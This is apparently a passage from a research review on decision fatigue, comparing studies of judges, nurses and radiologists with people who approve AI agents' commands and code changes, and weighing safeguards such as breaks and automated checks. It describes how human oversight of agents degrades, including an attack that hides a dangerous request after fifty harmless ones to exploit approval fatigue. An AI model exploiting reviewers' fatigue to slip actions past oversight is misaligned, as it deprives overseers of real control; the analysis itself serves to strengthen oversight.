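If glutamate builds up over several hours, it could contribute to a decline at the end of a shift. It is a less likely explanation for the drop in recalls by breast-screening readers, because almost half of that drop occurred within the first 40 women. The glutamate experiment did not measure how quickly people recover, so we cannot use it to predict whether a lunch break would be long enough to recover.

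### Attention during monotonous work

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He described his main test in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, for two hours. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer took a double step, and participants had to press a key when they noticed it. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second, and the miss rate rose little after that.

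Mackworth found that half-hour rests between half-hour watches prevented the decline. A telephone message asking participants to do better also restored their performance for a while. The message gave them no rest, so at least part of the decline had a cause that encouragement could reverse.

Researchers still disagree about whether such tasks demand too much attention or too little. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue for the overload account, in which constant watching wears down attention faster than people can restore it. People do rate these tasks as demanding. On this account, performance should decline faster when signals are harder to detect. Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) fell when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In less demanding tasks, detections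 more often declined because observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting signals.

Supporters of the underload account think monotony lets the mind wander. In a test that Robertson, Manly and colleagues introduced in 1997, people press a key for every digit except 3. They tend to speed up just before mistakenly pressing the key for a 3, as if they had stopped paying attention. Critics reply that people may be trading accuracy for speed. If underload is the problem, making the task more varied or demanding should help, but if overload is the problem, it could make things worse.

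Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) combine the two accounts. They propose that people have as much attention at the end of a task as at the start, but gradually lose control over it, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. Their proposal fits both the strain people report and the benefit of a telephone message.

Any of these accounts could apply to cancer screening, where nearly every image is normal. They fit parole hearings much less well, because each prisoner is a new case and deserving requests are probably not rare.

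### Learning a quicker rule

People may also decide differently because they have learned something. Suppose a nurse asks ten questions on each of her first few calls about sore throats, then realises that four of them are nearly always enough to decide. Her calls become shorter and she gives her usual rating more often. A researcher might interpret both changes as fatigue, although her decisions could be just as accurate as before.

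A related process is calibration, in which people work out what a typical case looks like before making extreme judgements. Unkelbach, Ostheimer and colleagues (2012) argue in *A calibration explanation of serial position effects in evaluative judgments* that judges avoid very high and very low marks at the start of a series because something better or worse might follow. Strong candidates therefore get higher marks if they appear later, and weak candidates get lower ones.

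Learning should produce the biggest changes early, when there is most to learn, and have less effect on experienced people. Breast-screening readers did change most early on. They also became faster without a clear loss of d′, as we would expect if they had found a more efficient way to read. But they recalled more women again after a break, and they would not have forgotten a new method in 20 minutes, so calibration fits their results better than a new rule does. Learning is a poor explanation for the Israeli parole decisions, because judges with over 20 years of experience should have little to relearn after each meal.

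A quicker rule can do harm. If the six questions that the nurse drops help only to detect a rare emergency, her accuracy will look the same over hundreds of calls until she misses that emergency. A researcher would need to check the rare cases separately to see the harm.

### Telling the explanations apart

Recovery after a break is weak evidence for any one explanation, because nearly all of them are consistent with it. A lack of recovery, as in the American bail court, is more informative. Researchers could distinguish the explanations better by raising the stakes or changing the task partway through a session, especially if they measured accuracy as well as outcome rates.

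The table gives the main prediction of each account for someone whose decisions have already changed during a session.

| Account | After a rest | After higher stakes | After a change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion, original version | Recovers | Little lasting improvement, because the resource is low | No recovery if the new task also needs self-control |
| Ego depletion, conservation version | Recovers, perhaps even shortly before an expected rest | Improves now, but does worse later | Little recovery unless the new task matters more |
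| Opportunity cost | Recovers only if the rest makes the alternatives less attractive | Improves immediately | Improves if the new task seems more worthwhile |
| Metabolic fatigue | Recovers, but nobody knows how quickly | May improve, but control remains costly | Improves if the new task needs less deliberate control |
| Vigilance decrement, overload | Recovers | Limited improvement | Improves if the new task is less demanding |
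| Vigilance decrement, underload | Recovers, as it might after any interruption | Improves | Improves if the new task is more engaging |
| Learning | No change, unless the person loses their sense of a typical case | No change, unless the person stops trusting the quicker rule | Starts learning again if the new task is unfamiliar |

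## What happens when people review many AI proposals?

Two experiments have tracked reviewers' errors on AI proposals over a session, with opposite results. In the larger one, people missed more dangerous commands after answering dozens of permission requests. In the smaller one, programmers fixed more faults in the second half of the session, after seeing their results from the first half. Most other research measures how often people approve AI proposals or how much review the proposals get, neither of which shows whether the reviewers were right.

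### Dangerous commands after many prompts

The larger experiment used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default setting, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Its developer, Anthropic, later added auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which the company used to justify switching many users to auto mode.

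Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command could not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a difference equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.75.

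This study comes close to directly testing decision fatigue in people who review AI proposals, because the right answer was clear and the researchers knew how many prompts each tester had already answered. But testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so they would have let most of them through even if they had stayed as careful as they were at the start.

Anthropic gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command at each position. If the refusal rate never rose above 17%, an overall average of 13.6% means that at most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 prompts. The true number may be much smaller, but even with 100 testers, the fall in the refusal rate would be too large to be due to chance.

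It is harder to say that fatigue caused the fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading may get through more prompts, and so be more likely to reach the 50th. Choosing the command's position at random from a range that every tester reached would solve this problem, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position. Testers who had just seen 50 harmless prompts also had good reason to expect another, as in the prevalence effect. It is unlikely that the late commands were just harder to recognise, because auto mode blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had been.

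The published figures also leave out how often testers refused safe commands. Without that, we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early on, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday work. Two very different changes would fit the results (here a "hit" is a refusal of a dangerous command):

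| | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Late: less discerning | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Late: readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiment.

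### Why a high approval rate is not proof of carelessness

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later announcement. Neither publication explains which users or months its figure covers, so the difference may not be a real increase.

Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests many users click without reading, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone can't show how carefully users review commands. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%, more than real users do. A reviewer who catches nine of the 10 and needlessly refuses 21 safe commands approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 commands at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

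Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. They may reject a sensible plan just because they want the work done another way, but they seldom have a reason like that to refuse a routine command. The rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that users read plans and ignore prompts to approve commands, though people often interpret it that way.

Prompts can also be hard to judge even when the reader is alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever the script contains, which the user cannot see.

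#### People who stop reviewing

Approval rates also leave out people who have turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the people who use it from the command line have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That may be right, but a user who turns off prompts before starting work has not yet made any decisions that day, and may have concluded from experience that the prompts aren't worth the time. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reported cases of damaged files, but we can't tell from these reports how risky it is, since nobody knows how many sessions used it without any damage.

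Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one at a time, but they interrupt the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this finding from an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. According to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong.

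Anthropic suggests that trust builds up gradually, but also notes that some users may be changing a default they never liked (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Either way, the change happens over hundreds of sessions, so these figures are not evidence of decision fatigue.

#### What users report

Many people admit to approving AI requests carelessly. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or hurry, and should not count as evidence that the user trusts the agent.

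Developers call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity each identified it as a central weakness of asking people to approve every action. Their agreement shows that the industry takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure the problem. The term also covers several different things. A break should help a tired user, but a user who has learned to ignore a familiar prompt will ignore it even when rested.

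### Experiments with a known right answer

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

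The 34 participants who had to review every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. If we treat approving a necessary action as a hit, these figures give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of −0.66, which means the participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

Some of those approvals were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome. Only seven approved a public post announcing that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, they approved 32% of the unnecessary actions.

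Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, an AI model approved the actions it classified as safe and left participants with ten decisions. In the other, participants first set general rules, such as always asking before spending money, and then made an average of 10.9 decisions. The first group approved 46.1% of the unnecessary actions they saw and the second approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. If prompts wear people down, the groups with fewer prompts should have approved a smaller share. People who had set their own rules may have felt already protected.

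This is only weak evidence against fatigue. Participants in the 18-prompt group spent about 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision, so they had little time to get tired. The group with rules saw only the actions its rules sent back for a decision, and Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. The published results do not compare early and late decisions.

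#### Programmers who improved during the session

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for longer. In the study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed a test for another, and code with a hidden fault for the third. The code with the hidden fault passed the automatic checks, so participants had to read the code or run their own tests to find the fault.

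Participants fixed the hidden fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round can't explain the improvement. But participants saw their first-round results before they continued, and many learned that they had missed something. This feedback may have helped them more than any fatigue hurt them. Testing this would have required a second group that continued without feedback.

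People who missed a fault were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time was a better guide to whether they had fixed the hidden fault. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a fault after finding it, so making reviewers spend longer would not necessarily help.

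A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, it suggests that recent experience can sharply change a reviewer's performance within a few minutes, which would be too fast to be caused by fatigue.

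### More code than reviewers can read

In software companies, programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the shared code. AI tools can increase the number of pull requests much faster than a company can find people to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company, who produced 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI.

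By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Review changed in several ways:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
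| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of detailed work as the amount of code grew. The fall in the share of pull requests with written comments therefore need not mean that reviewers were exhausted, since fully rested reviewers with the same working hours would also have had more code to review.

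An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. The study by He and colleagues had no data on how long reviewers spent reading or whether they approved more readily late in the day.

#### What the flat merge and revert rates show

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that reversed an earlier change. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is a fair reading, because reversals should have become more common if reviewers had started approving many changes that immediately broke the product.

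The flat rates do not show that reviewers were as accurate as before. A merge rate is an approval rate and has all the problems described above. Developers reverse a change when they notice a fault they consider serious enough, so the reversal rate misses faults that nobody has found yet and those that developers repair with a new change. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

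Automated review could also hide a decline in human accuracy. Suppose ten in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and human reviewers used to catch eight of them. If they now catch only four and automated tools catch another four, two would still reach customers, and the number of reversals would stay the same.

#### Open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit many AI-written changes, rather than from reviewers generally letting AI code through without formal review.

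*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. But when people do review AI-generated code, they may discuss it more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

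*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies of repositories reveal little about how individual reviewers judge a change. Maintainers may leave a change unreviewed because they are tired, they trust the author, or the change corrects a spelling mistake.

### Later files in a code review

Research on ordinary code review has directly measured the effect of position, though only within a single review. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change to five files. They hid one fault in the first file and a different one in the last, swapped the two faults in a second version, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the versions.

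| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is statistically significant only for the first fault. But every participant had one fault in the first file and one in the last, so the results for the two faults can be combined. Of the 50 people who found exactly one fault, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

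Because the researchers switched the faults at random, this is good evidence that position affects accuracy, but it is less clear that fatigue is the reason. The files were only 44 to 63 lines long, and participants had the first on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have run out of patience, or decided after four files that they had done enough. Most participants believed position had made no difference to them.

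The effect looks much smaller in everyday projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, traced files from 330,343 pull requests to see whether developers later changed them to fix a bug. Developers did so for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed 30th. Differences between the files could account for much of this gap, because only very large pull requests have a 30th file and alphabetical order places different kinds of file at each end of the list. The measure is also very broad, since more than half of all files eventually counted as faulty.

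Reviewers spread their attention more thinly across larger pull requests. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. But the rate of later bug fixes was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for very small and very large ones. This casts some doubt on the common advice to keep every change as small as possible, although a one-file change may often be an urgent repair to code that was already unreliable.

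Neither study recorded how long reviewers had been working before they opened the pull request. The studies therefore measure changes from the top of a single review to the bottom, but not the effect of reviewing for several hours.

### Repeated alerts and wrong suggestions

Hospitals met a similar problem long before coding agents existed. Their prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of these messages quickly if they seem irrelevant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that people blame "alert fatigue" for this without defining it well. They separate two possible mechanisms:

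- Cognitive overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work, and from the effort of picking out the useful alerts. A doctor with a lighter list should respond to more of them.
- Desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert again and again. A lighter list would not help, but removing the repeats would.

Testers in the Claude Code experiment who had answered 50 permission prompts had done more work and had also seen more repetition, so either or both could explain the fall in refusals. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some testers 50 varied prompts and others 50 nearly identical ones.

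Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave bad timing as a third reason for dismissing alerts. One said that an alert about a patient's resuscitation status appeared when they opened the chart to do something else. A clinician could reasonably dismiss it at that moment without having either kind of fatigue. Some participants reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, because they had stopped relying on them.

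Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first decision of the day. A person who trusts a machine's suggestions may stop looking for problems it did not flag. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested this with novices who inspected written software requirements for flaws such as vague wording. They detected flaws less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and took about as long. They were no worse at judging the severity of flaws they had found. Participants who used ChatGPT on their first inspection also learned less from that inspection, so early reliance on AI may affect later work in a way that a researcher could mistake for fatigue.

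An experiment that gives people wrong suggestions can measure automation bias. To detect decision fatigue as well, researchers would have to place the wrong suggestions at different points in a session and check whether people accept more of them later.

### What each study measured

Few studies of AI proposals or code review measured errors, and fewer still compared early decisions with late ones.

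| Study | Approval or review rate | Review time | Errors | Change within a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | Dangerous commands only | No | Yes | Yes; errors rose |
| Anthropic's usage figures | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes; errors fell after feedback |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Time to merge, not reading time | Only indirectly, through reversals and bug fixes | No |
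| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fregnan and colleagues (no AI) | No | Yes | Yes | Within one review; errors rose for one of two faults |
| Rahman and colleagues | Comments per file | No | Only indirectly, through bug fixes | Within one review; slight rise |

Neither of the two experiments that tracked errors on AI proposals over a session tested whether a break restores performance.

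## Do the court and clinic findings transfer to AI review?

The findings transfer only in part, and we cannot assume that tired reviewers of AI proposals will err in the same direction. Fatigue may push a judge to refuse parole because refusing is easier, but for most people who review AI proposals, approving is easier. Some writers on AI take the transfer for granted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, lists decision fatigue among several "well-studied mechanisms" that weaken human scrutiny. Researchers have studied it in courts and clinics, with mixed results, but hardly at all in people who review AI proposals.

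### How similar is the work?

| | Parole hearings | Telephone triage | Mammogram reading | AI permission prompts | AI code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default option | Refuse or defer | Same-day referral (Scotland); nurse's usual rating (Sweden) | Return the woman to routine screening | Approve | Usually approve without comment |
| Pace | About 6 minutes a case | Calls of 7.6 minutes, almost 5 minutes apart (Sweden) | Median of 36 seconds a woman | Often seconds | Minutes or longer |
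| Bad or urgent cases | Weak requests probably common | Highest urgency in 16% of rated calls (Sweden) | Cancer in about 1 woman in 100 | Dangerous commands probably rare | Rate of serious faults unknown |
| Feedback | Only on prisoners released | Not reported | Audits and monthly reviews of missed cancers | Only if damage becomes visible | Some from tests, some from later bugs |
| Stakes | Liberty and public safety | A missed emergency | A missed cancer or needless tests | Usually low, occasionally severe | Trivial to severe |
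| Control over breaks | Judge chooses | Lunch and one or two short breaks | Reader chooses | User chooses | Reviewer usually chooses |
| Machine recommendation | None | Software supports the nurse's decision | None reported | Every prompt is a machine's proposal | AI wrote the change, and automated tools may have checked it |

Reading mammograms is the closest match to answering permission prompts. In both, people make quick decisions about a long run of cases that are nearly all harmless, and letting a case through takes the least effort. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the English screening trial, describes the work as repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging", which would be true of answering permission prompts too.

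However, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain that the readers in that trial were specialists who had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and formally audit their own performance. A programmer answers prompts in the middle of other work and may never find out that one was dangerous. The later analysis of long reading sessions used only first readers' decisions, which they made before anyone had recommended an answer, so it can't show whether people accept wrong suggestions more readily late in a session.

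Telephone triage is closer to reviewing a suggested diagnosis, because the nurses already use decision-support software. Parole hearings are most like reviewing an occasional weighty request, such as an AI agent's request for access to a company's customer records. The right answer may be debatable, and refusing leaves things as they are, so a tired reviewer might well refuse.

Code review involves searching a long, complicated piece of work for an unknown number of faults. None of these jobs is much like that, though food-safety inspection is closer.

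### Which way would a tired reviewer err?

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. If that decline compounds, they would cite about 12% fewer at the fifth inspection than at the first (0.9685⁴ ≈ 0.88). Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer when an inspection was likely to make them finish late, which looks more like hurry than fatigue.

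Ibanez and Toffel contrast their inspectors with the Israeli judges, who became harsher over the day. Being harsh takes an inspector extra work, such as checking a walk-in freezer, recalling the relevant rule and documenting the violation, so an inspector who saves effort becomes more lenient. Ibanez and Toffel report that inspectors were not simply leaving cleaner businesses until last. But nobody independently checked the same kitchens, so we can't be sure that every missing citation was a missed violation.

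Most AI review is like inspection in this respect. Approving a command takes one click, whereas refusing it means working out what is wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies permission. The new route may need permission too, so the user may have to review another request.

Rejecting is sometimes the easier option. For example, a volunteer who maintains an open-source project and receives fifty unsolicited AI-written changes can close them all unread. An organisation therefore has to find out which option is easier for its own reviewers before it can predict how fatigue would affect them.

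### What a change in the reviewer would cost

Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A fresh reviewer rejects 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Counting the rejection of a bad proposal as a hit:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93

If the reviewer becomes readier to approve but no less discerning, d′ stays the same. Once only 1% of good proposals are rejected, the hit rate follows:

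z(hit rate) = 2.93 + z(0.01) = 2.93 − 2.33 = 0.60, so the hit rate ≈ 73%

The reviewer now misses 27% of the 20 bad proposals, or about 5.5. The other rows come from the same formula.

| | Bad ones approved | Good ones rejected | Approval rate | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 49 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Tired: readier to approve | 5.5 | 10 | 97.6% | 98.5% | 2.93 | 0.86 |
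| Tired: readier to reject | 0.4 | 196 | 78.4% | 80.4% | 2.93 | −0.62 |
| Tired: less discerning | 7 | 49 | 93.8% | 94.4% | 2.00 | 0.64 |

A reviewer who becomes more willing to approve proposals is right more often overall, because good proposals outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, but also approves nearly three times as many bad ones. This change makes the results worse if approving a bad proposal does more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Becoming more willing to reject proposals improves the results only if approving a bad one does more than about 90 times as much harm.

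The less discerning reviewer is worse than the fresh one however we weigh wrong approvals against wrong rejections, yet the approval rate rises by only half a percentage point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. Such tracking would show a large change in criterion but could easily miss this loss of sensitivity.

### The case for transfer

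If a long run of decisions changes people's behaviour anywhere, it should do so in AI review, which has more of the features that should cause decision fatigue than a courtroom does. The Israeli judges heard at most 35 cases a day, each about a different person. A programmer can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, many of them about similar commands. Faults are rare, so approvals usually turn out well and the programmer has less reason to read the next prompt. Approving is also quicker than refusing.

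There is also evidence from desk work. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their accuracy fell and they relied more on rules of thumb. Forecasts can later be checked against a company's actual earnings, so this is a decline in decision quality and not just a change in what analysts preferred. Analysts may also have been more rushed on days with many forecasts, but many people who review AI proposals are rushed too.

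The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Even a modest decline in reviewer accuracy could matter if someone exploits it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker who influenced an agent could make it send fifty harmless requests before a dangerous one. The reviewer's average error rate over a session would then understate the risk, because the attacker would send the dangerous request when the reviewer was most likely to miss it.

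### The case against transfer

In the best-controlled test in a job with real consequences, the Swedish nurses did skilled, repetitive work for hours and their decisions hardly changed. If decision fatigue were a general feature of such work, the researchers should have found it there.

AI review also lacks the short-lived signals that make attention fail in laboratory studies. A code change stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, as a mammogram does, whereas a radar signal disappears whether or not the operator has noticed it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that detection may have held up in breast screening because the images stay on the screen and readers control their own pace and breaks. They also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, in which those who could continue for up to an hour detected about the same share of simulated weapons and other threats as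 those who worked for the usual 20 minutes.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), in which people compared pairs of texts and picked the one they thought was human-written. Their accuracy was almost the same in the early, middle and late thirds of a session, but it was not far from chance throughout, so it had little room to fall.

Tools can also do much of the checking, and a reviewer's fatigue matters less if the tools have already caught most of the faults. Software tests work as well at 5pm as at 9am, and Anthropic reports that its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment and that this rate did not fall in longer sessions.

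The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI review is self-paced. A programmer can take as long as they like over one change, but other changes pile up in the meantime. The baggage screeners showed signs of a decline when images came quickly. The reassuring breast screening results are therefore a better guide to a reviewer with a manageable list than to one whose workload has doubled. They are also a better guide to specialists than to someone clicking through prompts to get back to work.

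### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Most of the evidence for the usual safeguards comes from other kinds of work.

#### Breaks

Breaks are easy to arrange, but decisions changed after a break in only some of the courts and clinics that researchers studied. In breast screening, readers recalled more healthy women after a break. The equivalent in AI review would be a reviewer who rejects more proposals after lunch, including good ones. That would help only if the reviewer had become too ready to approve.

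Baggage screeners reported more engagement if they could choose when to stop, so it makes sense to offer breaks without a fixed timetable. The case for limiting very long days and night work is stronger, because radiologists became worse at telling fractures from normal bone.

#### Batch limits

Researchers disagree about how many mammograms a person should read in one sitting, and we can't infer from either of the limits they suggest how many commands or code changes a person can review.

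Limiting the size of each code change has only indirect support. Rahman and colleagues' estimate implies that adding ten files to a change lowers the odds of a comment on any given file by about 60%. But they warn that many comments concern style or ask for clarification, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed faults. Splitting a large change also leaves the same amount of code to read. A simpler remedy is to list the riskiest file first, since Fregnan and colleagues found that a file's position affected whether reviewers caught the fault in it, for one of the two faults they planted.

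#### A second reviewer in the opposite order

This safeguard has had the largest trial, and it made no detectable difference to cancer detection. The benefit is usually small. Suppose that each reviewer misses a share *a* of the bad cases in the first half of a batch and *b* in the second, and that they make their mistakes independently. Reversing the order then reduces the share that both miss by:

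(a − b)² / 2

A second reviewer may be worth having, but the order in which they work is unlikely to matter much. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early and 95% late. At those rates, having the second reviewer work in reverse order would catch less than one extra dangerous command in every 100 (0.12² / 2 ≈ 0.7%). Reversing the order is also impractical for live prompts, because the agent is waiting for an answer.

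#### Planted test cases

Planting proposals with known faults is the best way to measure reviewers' accuracy. Airport security does this routinely by adding simulated threats to X-ray images. It is less clear whether planted cases make people more accurate. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which baggage screeners still missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

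A planted fault might put a code reviewer on guard, though perhaps only briefly. Similarly, food inspectors cited 1.51% more violations for each additional violation they had found at the previous business. The published version of that research, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if this effect were twice as strong and they did not find fewer violations as the day went on.

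Testers must also score how people handle good proposals, because a company that scored reviewers only on catching planted faults might reward them for rejecting everything. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered non-experts' accuracy from 51% to 34% on an art task and from 51% to 44% on a dermatology task. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42).

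#### Fewer but weightier approvals

Microsoft has argued that AI systems should send people only higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The idea is attractive because reviewers would see fewer proposals and a larger share of them would be bad, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If a filter cleared 900 of the 980 good proposals in the worked example and passed on all 20 bad ones, one in five of the remaining proposals would be bad, instead of one in 50.

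The evidence supports the filter more than the remaining human review. Anthropic's automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those. Combining the check with the testers' refusals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the unnecessary actions they saw, so reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people careful.

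A filter's mistakes are also harder to correct, because nobody reviews what it clears. If it wrongly cleared 11% of the bad proposals in the example, about two would pass without review, as many as the fresh reviewer missed without the filter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People can review these changes properly only if the request explains what the action will do, not just which command the agent would run.

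### An experiment that could settle the question

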